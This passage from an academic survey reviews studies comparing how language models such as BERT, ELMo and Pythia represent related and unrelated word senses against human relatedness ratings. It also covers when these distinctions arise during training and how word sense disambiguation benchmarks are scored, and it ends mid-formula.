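Grouping a word's occurrences by sense treats all differences of sense alike. A model that separates river banks from savings banks passes, however far apart it puts them. But speakers find the animal and meat senses of *lamb* much closer than the two meanings of *bank*. If a model's vectors follow human judgement, the cosine distances d between them should follow the same order:

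d(same sense) < d(related senses) < d(unrelated senses).

The distances should also vary among related senses, because people see some as nearly identical and others as only loosely connected. Reproducing this variation is a harder test than separating the senses of *bank*.

### Arranging senses on a screen

In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) had students arrange the senses of a word on a screen, with related senses close together and unrelated ones far apart. Each sense came with its WordNet definition and an example from SemCor. The experiment covered 32 words with three to seven senses, and each of the 105 participants arranged 14 of the words. Some people used more of the screen than others, so the researchers divided each person's distances for a word by the largest one, then averaged the results across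 participants.

To compare BERT with human judgments, they averaged its vectors over the SemCor occurrences of each sense and measured the cosine distances between these averages. The rank correlation between human and BERT measures of relatedness was 0.57, compared with 0.06 for random arrangements. The correlation was higher for verbs (0.62) than for nouns (0.49), and higher for words with one or two dominant senses (0.57) than for words whose occurrences were spread more evenly over many senses (0.35).

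The researchers themselves then labelled each pair of senses as related or unrelated. Both people and BERT put unrelated senses further apart on average than related ones, although BERT's distances were more scattered. For *table*, BERT put the furniture sense closer to the sense of a table set for a meal than to the sense of a table of data. For the verb *cover*, whose senses are all related, the occurrences of most senses overlapped.

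Classifiers trained on BERT's vectors showed the same contrast, distinguishing unrelated senses almost perfectly, with an average F1 score of 0.99, but reaching only 0.75 for related ones. Nair and colleagues also used the classifiers' errors to measure relatedness, assuming that a classifier confuses similar senses more often. This measure correlated with the human arrangements at 0.65, compared with 0.52 for cosine distance on the same smaller set of words. A classifier can learn which dimensions matter for a particular word, whereas cosine distance uses all of them. But the classifiers also had labelled examples to learn from, and the calculation apparently included their correct answers, which would raise the correlation.

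A sense's average vector over natural sentences also reflects the topics in which the sense occurs. The furniture and data senses of "table" appear in very different texts, so BERT could put them far apart because of their topics, even if its vectors contained nothing about how the meanings are related.

### Sentences that differ in one word

Trott and Bergen (2021) largely removed this difference in *RAW-C* by changing only one word between sentences. For *bat*, the sentences were "He saw a fruit bat" and the same sentence with *furry*, *wooden* or *baseball* in place of *fruit*. The four sentences for each word make six pairs, two with the same sense and four with different senses, so the dataset's 112 words give 672 pairs. They classed 38 of the words as homonymous because dictionaries give their two meanings separate entries. The other 74 are polysemous, such as *lamb* in "marinated lamb"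 and "baby lamb".

Seventy-seven students rated how related two uses of a word were, from 0 for unrelated to 4 for the same meaning. The median was 4 for pairs with the same sense, 2 for related senses and 0 for unrelated ones. Ratings of related senses varied widely. One pair with distant senses was *atmosphere*, which referred to a hostile atmosphere in one sentence and a gaseous one in the other.

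BERT and ELMo both produced smaller distances for pairs with the same sense than for pairs with different senses. But the gap was not reliably larger for homonyms than for polysemous words, and Trott and Bergen call the models' ability to tell the two apart "marginal at best". The rank correlation between distance and the human ratings of relatedness was −0.58 for BERT and −0.53 for ELMo. The average participant's ratings correlated at 0.79 with those of the other participants.

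Trott and Bergen suggest that BERT did better in the study by Nair and colleagues because natural sentences contain more clues than a single changed word, although a single word was enough for people.

They also tested whether dictionary labels predict the ratings better than the models' distances do. The measure was the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − Σ (rating − prediction)² / Σ (rating − average rating)²,

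which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average rating. Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, repeated the comparison in Spanish with 102 nouns, 812 sentence pairs and BETO, a Spanish version of BERT. One of the nouns was *aceite*, which can mean cooking oil or motor oil.

| Information used to predict the ratings | R² in English | R² in Spanish |
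|---|---|---|
| Distances between vectors | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Dictionary labels | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The English distances come from BERT and ELMo combined. The labels in both languages record whether the sense is the same, and the English labels also record whether the word is a homonym. In both languages, the labels predicted the ratings much better than the distances did, and adding the distances to the labels improved the predictions only a little.

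Compared with people's judgments, the models' distances in English were too large between uses of the same sense and too small between unrelated meanings. Trott and Bergen infer that people use categories of some kind, probably with fuzzy boundaries, which make uses within a sense seem more alike and uses across senses less alike. The rating task may have encouraged people to use categories, since one end of the scale was "same meaning" and participants had to decide whether it applied.

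Rivière and colleagues also checked whether using a different layer would close the gap. BETO's sixth layer was best at distinguishing uses with the same sense from uses with different senses, but its last layer matched the ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Agreement between people was 0.77, and only about 5% of participants agreed with the others less well than BETO did. Larger models of the same general type matched the ratings more closely but still fell short of human agreement.

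RAW-C is also useful for GPT-type models, because the clue to a noun's sense comes before the noun. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses RAW-C's 504 noun pairs to track these models during training.

### Words that share a pattern of senses

Regular polysemy allows a stricter test. A model that has learned that the same word can name an animal and its meat should relate the two senses in a similar way for *lamb*, *chicken* and *pheasant*. Haber and Poesio (2020), in *Word Sense Distance in Human Similarity Judgements and Contextualised Word Embeddings*, began with ten expressions, each with a different pattern. They wrote two short sentences for each sense and collected similarity ratings from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings for some of the words, followed by the correlations between the ratings and each model's cosine similarities. For word2vec, the researchers averaged the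 vectors of all the words in the sentence.

| Word | Same sense | Related senses | BERT | ELMo | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *newspaper* | 99 | 78 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| *lunch* | 96 | 80 | 0.90 | −0.28 | −0.92 |
| *door* | 99 | 96 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| *wine* | 100 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| *glass* | 70 | 65 | −0.74 | −0.67 | −0.61 |
| *construction* | 86 | 60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

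People distinguished the senses more clearly in some patterns than in others. They hardly distinguished a door as an object from a door as an opening, but clearly distinguished the process of construction from its result. No model followed the ratings consistently. However, the correlations are very uncertain because a word with two senses provided only four sentence pairs. The only statistically significant correlation in the table is ELMo's for *newspaper*. The sentences for *glass* were also flawed, since people gave a rating of only 48 to one pair that was meant to share a sense.

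Haber and Poesio's 2021 study used 28 nouns, with several for most patterns, and included some unrelated meanings, such as *magazine* in the sense of a storage place. The next table gives average similarities on a scale from 0 to 1 and each model's correlation with the human ratings.

| | Same sense | Related senses | Unrelated senses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 | |
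| BERT-large | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| BERT-base | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| ELMo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| word2vec, sentence average | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

BERT-large's similarities were highest for pairs with the same sense, lower for related senses and lowest for unrelated senses, which matches the order of the human ratings. They covered a narrower range than the human ratings, but related senses fell at a similar point within it, about a sixth of the way from same sense to unrelated senses for BERT-large and about a fifth for people. The word2vec baseline gave unrelated senses slightly higher similarities than related ones. So BERT-large has information about relatedness that a simple average of static vectors lacks.

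The correlation of 0.69 probably overstates how well BERT-large captures degrees of relatedness among polysemous senses. Haber and Poesio found a correlation of only 0.21 for BERT-base in their earlier data. They attribute the improvement partly to the unrelated meanings, which fill the lower end of the scale and make a good fit easier. For the newer data, they also had more ratings and had replaced or removed unreliable items.

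BERT-large was less consistent than people across words with the same pattern of senses. For example, *newspaper* and *magazine* can each refer to an organisation, an object or its content. When people rated two of these senses as similar for *newspaper*, they usually did so for *magazine* too, and the ratings for the two words had a correlation of 0.89. For BERT-large the correlation was 0.65, which was not statistically significant with so few pairs of senses. Across all words that shared a pattern, the correlation was 0.53 for people and 0.27 for BERT-large. The model therefore seems to capture some of what these words have in common, but less than people do.

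Haber and Poesio also clustered the BERT-large vectors. The clusters matched the expected senses well for animal and meat, for food and event (as in *lunch*), and for process and result. For *newspaper*, the clustering separated the organisation from the object but divided the sentences about its content between the two. People in the 2020 study also rated the content sense as fairly similar to both of the others, so this division is not simply an error.

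The clusters were consistently wrong for words like *beer*, *wine*, *milk* and *juice*, which can mean a drink or its container. This may be partly because people also see little difference between these senses, as the rating of 92 for *wine* suggests. If speakers barely notice a distinction between senses, it is a poor standard for judging a model.

These results are more favourable to BERT than those from RAW-C, and the choice of words may partly explain why. Haber and Poesio point out that many of the polysemous words in RAW-C have senses connected by metaphor, which people may find less closely related than senses that follow regular patterns. They also object to phrases such as "ice cone" and "traffic cone", in which the added noun specifies the meaning more fully than ordinary sentences do. Their own sentences, however, differ in more than one word, which gave BERT more clues to the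 meaning.

### The shape of a word's vectors

A psychological theory by Jennifer Rodd treats a word's familiar meanings as points in a space, far apart for homonyms and closer together for polysemous words. This would help explain why people recognise homonyms more slowly than words with one meaning, but recognise words with many related senses more quickly. In *Shades of meaning*, Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) examined whether such an arrangement could arise from text alone.

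In one study, researchers collected about 2.6 million passages of roughly 100 words containing words from earlier psychology experiments, and took each word's vector from the last layer of BERT-large. For each word, they calculated the average cosine distance between all pairs of its vectors. Homonyms and polysemous words both had more widely spread vectors than words with one meaning. Polysemous words appeared to have an even greater spread than homonyms, although theory might suggest the opposite because the senses of a polysemous word are related. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the senses of polysemous words differ greatly in how closely they are related. Overall spread is also a poor measure of relatedness, because it depends on how many senses a word has and how varied its contexts are.

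They then looked more closely at *bark* and *shade*, using 500 passages for each word. They labeled the senses by having a program translate the passages into Italian, which has separate words for a dog's bark and the bark of a tree. This gave two senses for *bark* and 14 for *shade*. In a two-dimensional plot, *bark* formed two distinct groups, while the groups for *shade* overlapped.

| Average cosine similarity | *bark* | *shade* |
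|---|---|---|
| Within a sense | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Between senses | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The gap between the two rows is 0.08 for *bark* and 0.04 for *shade*, so the unrelated meanings of *bark* are more clearly separated than the related senses of *shade*. But the second row, which compares different senses directly, differs by only 0.02 between the words. The contrast looks much stronger in the plots than in these averages.

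The researchers also trained a classifier on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. When people, rather than the translation program, chose the sense labels, the classifier was correct for 98% of the passages with *bark* and 84% of those with *shade*. The result for *shade* shows that BERT's vectors contain a lot of information about fairly fine distinctions, even where the groups overlap. Its lower score does not by itself show that related senses have more similar vectors, because choosing among 14 senses is harder than choosing between two. The comparison also covers only one homonym and one polysemous word, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

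### Concreteness and the senses of the body

Similarity ratings show how close two senses are but not how they differ. Bruera, Zamani and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy through the lens of psycholinguistic variables*, therefore measured specific properties of a word's meaning in context. They chose 25 nouns with a concrete and an abstract sense and combined each with four verbs. In "open the book", for example, "book" refers to an object, while in "explain the book" it refers to the content. For each of the 100 phrases, 25 volunteers rated how concrete the noun was and how strongly its meaning involved sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste.

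The two kinds of phrases differed most in their ratings for concreteness, sight and touch. The ratings represent a change of sense as a shift along several scales, so no one has to decide where one sense ends and the next begins. The ratings were also very reliable, so disagreement among the volunteers is unlikely to explain a model's errors.

The researchers tested how well static and contextual models could predict the ratings and distinguish the concrete sense from the abstract one. Their static baseline, an older design than word2vec, counted the words that occurred within five words on either side of a target word in a large collection of web pages, and gave more weight to pairs that occurred together more often than chance would predict. The contextual models consistently did better than the static ones but still left much room for improvement.

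The researchers deliberately used concrete verbs for the concrete senses and abstract verbs for the abstract ones, so a model could predict part of a noun's rating from the verb alone. But they matched the two sets of phrases for length and frequency, which rules out some simpler explanations.

### Newer models and ratings by prompting

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and similar models. In the GPT-type models that Scott and colleagues tested, homonyms and words with an older and a newer related meaning, such as *cloud*, gave nearly the same results. In GPT-2, the average cosine distance for the related meanings was 0.19 in the middle layers and 0.15 in the late layers, each only 0.02 to 0.03 below the figure for homonyms.

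This suggests that the distances depend little on how related the senses are, but the choice of examples probably reduced the difference. The weather and photo-storage senses of "cloud" are connected by metaphor but belong to very different topics. The researchers also kept only sentence pairs that led the model to clearly different next-word predictions. That rule would tend to exclude closely related senses, the ones most likely to have a small distance. The study was not designed to test graded relatedness, and it did not collect human ratings.

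Researchers can also test a current model by asking it directly how similar two uses of a word are. According to *Towards a Psychological Generalist AI* (2023), a survey of language models in psychology, Sean Trott found that GPT-4's judgements about the meanings of English words correlated positively with human judgements. In some cases, GPT-4 agreed with the human ratings better than people agreed with one another.

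The ratings a model gives when prompted may not match the distances between its vectors. In the 2024 study by Luca Capone and colleagues, ratings from models further trained to follow instructions agreed moderately with human ratings but only weakly with the models' own vectors. So a low correlation between vector distances and human ratings does not show that a model lacks information about how senses are related.

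Scott and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the late layers, where vectors move closer together while predictions move apart, but they did not test this explanation by collecting ratings from their models. Their figures also show that different predictions are not enough to explain graded ratings. In GPT-2's late layers, the average divergence between predictions was 16.5 for homonyms such as *bank* and 16.0 for words with related meanings such as *mouse*, so ratings based on this divergence alone would barely distinguish the two groups.

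The two measures also give the model different information. The vectors usually come from two sentences that the model processes separately, whereas a prompt contains both complete sentences and an instruction to compare them. When prompted, the model can use the words after the ambiguous one, as well as anything it has learned from dictionaries and other writing about word meanings. Prompted ratings are therefore better evidence of what a model can infer about two senses than of how it represents each sense when it processes an ordinary sentence.

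## When sense distinctions appear during training

Saying that sense distinctions "emerge" in language models can mean three things: that a model learns to separate senses without labels in its training text, that the separation appears at a particular point in training, or that large models separate senses and small ones do not. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) use the third meaning in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. These claims are independent. For example, a small model might learn to separate senses without labels, either gradually or suddenly.

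### Why predicting words separates senses

A GPT-type model uses its vector at the latest word to predict the next one. After "The fruit bat", likely words include *flew*, and after "The baseball bat" they include *cracked*. Suppose each has a probability of 0.2 after its own phrase and never follows the other. If the two phrases are equally common and the model has the same vector for *bat* in both, the best it can do is to give each word a probability of 0.1. Training tries to minimise the loss, which for each word is

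loss = −log P(next word | preceding words).

With natural logarithms, the loss on these words is 1.61 if the model separates the two phrases and 2.30 if it does not. Training therefore favours changes that move the two vectors apart, even though nothing in the text marks *bat* as ambiguous. Word2vec also learns by prediction, but it cannot make this change.

Separating senses helps much less when one of them is rare. If the baseball phrase made up only 1% of the cases, merging the two senses would add about 0.06 to the average loss on these words, compared with 0.69 when they are equally common. Separation doesn't help where both senses lead to the same next words. Training on prediction favors separating contexts that continue differently, which often but not always means separating senses.

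Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give a mathematical account of this process. They consider a table S with a row for every word and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context somewhere in the training text and 0 if it never does. After subtracting the average of each column, they split the table into a set of independent patterns by singular value decomposition:

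S − column averages = UΣVᵀ.

Each pattern contrasts some words and contexts with others, and the numbers in Σ give its strength. The analysis shows that training arranges the model's vectors along the same patterns and that the model learns the stronger ones first, although it never builds this table. In a small artificial language with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is the tulip", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

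On this account, "fruit bat" and "baseball bat" get different vectors because their columns differ, and broad distinctions should appear before fine ones. However, the derivation makes strong simplifications. It treats each context's vector as a free parameter, which ignores how a transformer computes it, and the result about the order of learning comes from a simple two-layer network. The study also did not test ambiguous words.

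### Two early jumps in the Pythia models

To find out when a model begins to separate senses, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Pythia, a family of GPT-type models, has 154 published checkpoints for each model. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and all learned from the same English text of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

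In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott tracked these models on the 504 noun pairs from RAW-C, in which only the word before the noun changes, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors. They calculated R², the share of the variance in human relatedness ratings that these distances explained. They did this for every layer and followed the one with the highest R² at the end of training.

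The final score was 0.15 for the Pythia model with 14 million parameters, 0.52 for the one with 410 million and 0.60 for the one with 6.9 billion, the best of the family. Agreement between people was 0.64. Distances from BERT and ELMo together explained only 0.37 in the original RAW-C study, although that figure also covers verbs. The larger Pythia models therefore come much closer to human ratings than those older models, at least for nouns that come after the clue to their meaning.

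Most of the early improvement came in two jumps, at training steps 1,000 and 2,000, when the models had processed 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The smallest model had almost reached its final score by step 2,000, just 1.4% of the way through training. Larger models kept improving long after that. The exact timing is uncertain for all but the smallest model, because the researchers examined all 154 of its checkpoints but only 20 for each of the others. Those 20 included steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000, so a change that shows up at step 1,000 could have begun any time after step 512.

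### Attention heads that find the clue

Rivière and Trott then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the improvement. The vector for *lamb* can reflect *marinated* only if some attention head passes information from *marinated* to *lamb*. For every head at every checkpoint, they measured the attention weight from the ambiguous word to the disambiguating word, and looked for heads where this weight rose and fell with R² over training.

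Two of the smallest model's 24 heads, both in the third of its six layers, fitted this description. By the end of training, one of them, head 2, gave an average of 76% of its attention to the disambiguating word. The 410-million-parameter model, which has 384 heads, had many more candidates, mostly in the first four layers.

In RAW-C, the disambiguating word comes right before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would do just as well on these sentences. The researchers compared each head's attention to the disambiguating word with its attention to preceding words in general. Both heads in the small model attended more strongly to the disambiguating word at some checkpoints, but only head 2 still did at the end of training. In the larger model, 11 heads passed this test.

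When words were inserted between the clue and the ambiguous word, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 in the small model attended mainly to *of*, which suggests that it depended on position. The other candidate, head 1, still attended to *friendly*. When the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", or a noun earlier in the sentence, as in "The promise was broken", mostly other heads attended to it, and the heads for verbs were almost entirely different from those for nouns. The larger model had several heads that attended to the clue regardless of its position or part of speech, although some attended more to nouns than to verbs.

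Attention weights alone do not show that a head matters, so Rivière and Trott disabled the heads and measured R² again. In one version, they set the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, to zero. In another, they reset these matrices to their values from the first training step, so the head still took part in the calculation but had learned almost nothing. As a control, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

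In the small model, disabling the two candidate heads with zeros removed 21 percentage points more of the original score than disabling the control heads, and restoring the early values removed 33 points more. The difference between candidate and control heads first appeared at about step 1,000, when the score began to jump. Disabling head 1 did the most damage earlier in training and disabling head 2 did the most later, so the model seems to have shifted from relying on head 1 to relying on head 2.

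When the researchers disabled the six heads in the larger model that had done best across the tests, the effect was about 30 times smaller, and it disappeared in the final layer, which had the highest score. The obvious explanation is that other heads perform the same function. These six may also not be the most important heads for RAW-C, since the researchers chose them partly for how well they performed on altered sentences. The researchers could measure the effect of disabling them only on the original sentences, because they had no human ratings for the altered ones.

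### Whether the heads are specific to ambiguous words

None of these tests shows that the heads are specific to ambiguous words. The same heads might connect *marinated* with *pork*, which has only one relevant meaning, in the same way. Rivière and Trott raise this possibility and leave it open.

Their results from repeated training runs make this more plausible. They examined nine more versions of the smallest model, with the same design and training text but different random starting numbers. The score jumped at similar checkpoints in all of them, and attention to the clue changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The most attentive head was in the third layer in about half the versions and in the fourth in the rest, so the timing was more consistent than the location.

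In the same nine versions, they compared the probability of phrases in normal order, such as "wooden beam", with that of the reverse, "beam wooden". The preference for the normal order changed sharply at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and these changes predicted the changes in R² better than the amount of training did. A model that learns how modifiers combine with nouns would improve on RAW-C even if it treated ambiguous nouns like any others.

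Heads that attend to the previous word also appear at about this time. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured them on ordinary stories, using nine versions of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They emerged at about step 1,000 in all four sizes, somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. The early jump in R² may therefore largely reflect a general ability to use the previous word. It is harder to explain in this way the later improvement in larger models and the heads that still attend to a clue several words back.

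### What models learn before and after

Other checkpoint studies examine words in general rather than their senses, but they help place the two jumps within the course of training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared predictions from more than 1,400 checkpoints with simple statistics of the training text. The predictions first followed the frequency of each word, then the frequency of two-word sequences, and then that of sequences of three, four and five words. The pattern was the same in two kinds of network that are not transformers, so it does not depend on attention.

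This order limits how early a model can separate senses. A model that relies on two-word sequences makes the same prediction after every *bat*. It has to learn sequences of at least three words to predict *flew* after "fruit bat" and *cracked* after "baseball bat". But three-word sequences would be enough for many of the phrases in RAW-C, so an early improvement on RAW-C does not show that a model can already use a clue from elsewhere in a long sentence.

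In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared when models learn word forms with when their word vectors settle. They tested whether a model gave "I love books" a higher probability than "I love book", along with similar contrasts for verbs and pronouns. Pythia models began to prefer the correct forms within the first 100 million tokens, and this preference levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. They also measured the cosine similarity between each word's vector during training and its vector at the end. This similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion.

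The researchers treat this as evidence that models learn grammar before meaning, but their measure shows only how close a vector is to its final direction, not what information it contains. The jumps on RAW-C came at 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, long before the vectors settled, so the distances between a word's uses can begin to follow human ratings while the vectors are still changing a great deal.

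Models may learn the rare senses of a word later than the common ones. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn frequent tokens much earlier than rare ones, and the calculation for *bat* above suggests the same pattern for senses. But a frequent token can have a rare sense, so testing this would require following the common and rare senses of the same words through training.

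### Invented homonyms and invented general words

Researchers who study real words have to rely on dictionaries or human ratings to decide which senses exist. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, avoided this by inventing ambiguous words and training models from scratch on text that contained them. Each invented word replaced two existing ones, like the pseudowords of Arora and colleagues. The training data were two collections of simple text, one of cooking recipes and one of short children's stories.

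They invented two kinds of word. To make homonyms, they combined words with very different static vectors, so *structalade* stood for both *structure* and *marmalade*. To make hypernyms, which are more general terms, they combined similar words of the same category, so *papango* replaced *papaya* and *mango*. Unlike the ambiguous word *bat*, *papango* has one broad meaning that leaves open which fruit the writer had in mind.

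The researchers added between 1 and 50 such words of one kind to each collection. In half the versions they replaced every occurrence of the original words, and in the other half only 50%, so that *marmalade* still appeared alongside *structalade*. With the two unaltered collections, this gave 50 sets of training text. They trained a small six-layer GPT-2 model on each set and repeated every run three times.

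To see whether the models resolved the invented words, they used models trained with 50 of them and half the original words still in place. They compared neutral sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" with sentences that included a clue, such as "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade". After each layer they took the vector at the end of the sentence and calculated

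shift = ½ [cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁) + cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂)].

Here x₀ is the vector for the neutral sentence with the invented word, and x₁ and x₂ are the vectors for that sentence with an added clue to one meaning or the other. The vectors y₁ and y₂ come from neutral sentences that contain *marmalade* or *structure* in place of the invented word. A positive shift means the clue moved the sentence closer to the meaning it indicated.

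In the middle layers, a clue to the intended meaning clearly shifted the representations of invented homonyms towards that meaning. It had almost no effect on invented hypernyms, so "papango" stayed just as general when the text mentioned *mango*. Without a clue, the homonyms were closer to whichever original word was more frequent, much as a static vector is. The training text had no sense labels, so the homonym result is direct evidence that prediction alone can teach even a small model to resolve an artificial homonym.

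The contrast with general words is less certain. *Mango* and *papaya* already have similar vectors, which leaves little room for a shift. If a neutral *papango* sentence had a cosine of 0.95 with the *mango* sentence, a clue could add at most 0.05, whereas a homonym starting at 0.6 could gain up to 0.4. Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of the original words may explain the result. They prefer the interpretation that a model has to resolve an ambiguity to continue the text, but can leave a general word general if the difference does not affect what follows. This fits with how models are trained to predict text, but the experiment does not show which explanation is right. The measure also uses the vector at the end of the sentence, so it does not show how the vector of *structalade* itself changes.

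Ambiguity did not make the models worse overall. When the invented words replaced every occurrence of the originals, the models predicted more of the next tokens correctly, and the gain closely tracked how much less varied the vocabulary became. Some of this gain may be an artefact, because the program splits each invented word into several pieces, and the later pieces are easy to guess after the first. When half the original words remained, overall accuracy did not change significantly. But the models predicted passages with invented homonyms less accurately than other passages, and did even worse on passages with the words those homonyms partly replaced. Having two words for the same meaning therefore seems to add to the difficulty caused by ambiguity.

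### Whether senses appear only in large models

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is Word-in-Context, a test of word senses. When prompted with its questions, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and only PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

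The Pythia results show no such threshold. Even the smallest model's distances explained some of the variance in human ratings, and a tenfold increase in parameters raised R² by 0.16 on average. The gains diminished as models grew, and the model with 410 million parameters reached 92% of the largest model's score despite having only about 3% as many parameters. A model's vectors can thus distinguish a word's senses long before the model can answer a question about those senses.

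The choice of measure may also make progress look sudden. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that a measure that counts only exactly correct answers can stay near zero and then jump while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly. Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and found that, on six other tasks, the probabilities improved in small models whose answers were still no better than chance. They thought the explanation was incomplete because sudden jumps also occur in classification tasks, where each answer is a single choice.

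In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between small and large models in distinguishing the senses of *may* and *must*, but the models differed in more than size. "Alex must be at school", for example, can express an obligation or a conclusion about where Alex is. They tested seven models on 160 sentences, each preceded by a sentence that made one reading clear. Like Loureiro and Jorge, they gave each occurrence the sense with the nearest average vector. Guessing would be right half the time.

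| Model | Parameters | Training text | *may* | *must* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 110 million | large, varied | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | large, varied | 96% | 97% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | large, varied | 95% | 93% |
| Small GPT-2 | 14.8 million | Wikipedia | 74% | 66% |
| Small GPT-2 | 14.8 million | speech to children | 69% | 64% |
| Small RoBERTa | 12.7 million | Wikipedia | 44% | 38% |
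| Small RoBERTa | 12.7 million | speech to children | 49% | 55% |

The small models each learned from only about 5 million words. Başar and colleagues describe these models' results as near chance, although the two small GPT-2 models did somewhat better. The kind of training text made little difference, and the researchers conclude that size matters more. But the larger models had more parameters and far more training text, so the comparison cannot show which of the two helped. Among the larger models, size made no clear difference, and GPT-2 did slightly better than a Pythia model more than 50 times as large.

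Without an earlier sentence as context, the same GPT-2 model often defaulted to a word's more frequent sense. In general American English, *may* expresses possibility about 83% of the time and *must* expresses obligation about 84% of the time. In sentences from film subtitles and the European Parliament, the model recognised 99% of the cases where *may* expressed a possibility but only 26% of those where it gave permission. For *must*, it recognised 99% of the obligations and 8% of the conclusions. The pattern did not hold in mothers' speech to young children, where GPT-2 recognised only 27% of the cases where *may* expressed a possibility, although that test had just 16 examples of each sense.

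## What word sense disambiguation scores show

The most commonly cited evidence that pre-trained models encode word senses is their scores on word sense disambiguation. BERT raised these scores soon after its release, and by 2026 the best language models chose the right WordNet sense about 95% of the time. But most systems behind these scores combine a pre-trained model with labelled sentences, dictionary definitions and data on which sense is most common. The score alone does not show how much each component contributes.

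### The standard English test

In 2017, Alessandro Raganato and colleagues combined five earlier test sets into what became the standard test for English. Loureiro and colleagues report that it has 7,253 occurrences of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and that its words have 6.2 WordNet senses on average.

Researchers report the results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. A system that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.67. If a system answers every question, as most recent ones do, all three numbers equal its accuracy, so its F1 score is the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

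The most-frequent-sense baseline, which always chooses a word's most common sense regardless of the sentence, scores 64.8, so a system that scores 75 beats it by only about 10 points. The baseline scores 80.5 on adverbs but only 49.6 on verbs, which have the most finely divided senses. The verb *run* has 41 senses, twelve of which describe some kind of motion. When Loureiro and colleagues assigned each occurrence of a word the sense whose average BERT-large vector was nearest, they scored 63.2 on verbs. That is still low, but it is 13.6 points above the baseline, compared with a gain of 7.5 points on nouns.

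### Static and contextual vectors on the same test

An ideal comparison of static and contextual vectors would change the vectors and nothing else. The systems that Loureiro and colleagues compare on the standard test also differ in other ways, but some of them are fairly close:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Commonest sense | 64.8 |
| IMS, a classifier using hand-designed features of the context | 68.4 |
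| IMS with static embeddings added | 69.6 |
| Nearest average, ELMo vectors | 69.0 |
| Nearest average, BERT-base vectors | 72.2 |
| Nearest average, BERT-large vectors | 73.5 |

ELMo's contextual vectors did no better than static embeddings used in a good classifier. Averaging BERT-large's vectors beat the static embeddings by about 4 points, even though averaging is much simpler than training a classifier. So the advantage came with BERT in particular, not with contextual vectors in general.

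A system can score in the low 70s without a language model. SyntagRank, from 2020, scored 71.7 using a network of WordNet relations and pairs of words that often occur together. It came within a point of BERT-base without learning from labelled sentences.

The gap was wider on Word-in-Context, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A linear classifier with static fastText embeddings was correct 54.7% of the time, little better than guessing. BERT reached 69.6% after further training on the task, and people reach about 80%. BERT's advantage over fastText is not due to the vectors alone, because BERT processed the two sentences together and could compare them directly, which a linear classifier cannot easily do.

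### From averaged vectors to definitions

The nearest-average method is seriously limited because most WordNet senses never occur in SemCor, leaving no examples to average. For words that never occur in SemCor, Loureiro and colleagues used the most common sense.

Loureiro and Jorge's system, LMMS, filled the gap in two steps. It first gave each missing sense a vector derived from related senses in WordNet. Loureiro and colleagues explain in *LMMS Reloaded* that this covered every sense in WordNet. It then extended each sense vector with numbers that BERT computed from the sense's definition. The first step alone scored 73.8, hardly more than the 73.5 for plain averages with the fallback. Adding the definitions raised the score to 75.4.

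Later systems fine-tuned the pre-trained model itself to match contexts with definitions. GlossBERT takes the sentence with one candidate definition at a time and scores how likely they are to match. For a word with ten senses, it scores ten pairs and selects the sense with the highest score.

BEM uses two copies of BERT. One computes a vector c for the target word in its sentence, and the other computes a vector g(s) from the definition of each sense *s*. The probability of a sense is then

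P(s | sentence) = exp(c · g(s)) / Σ exp(c · g(k)),

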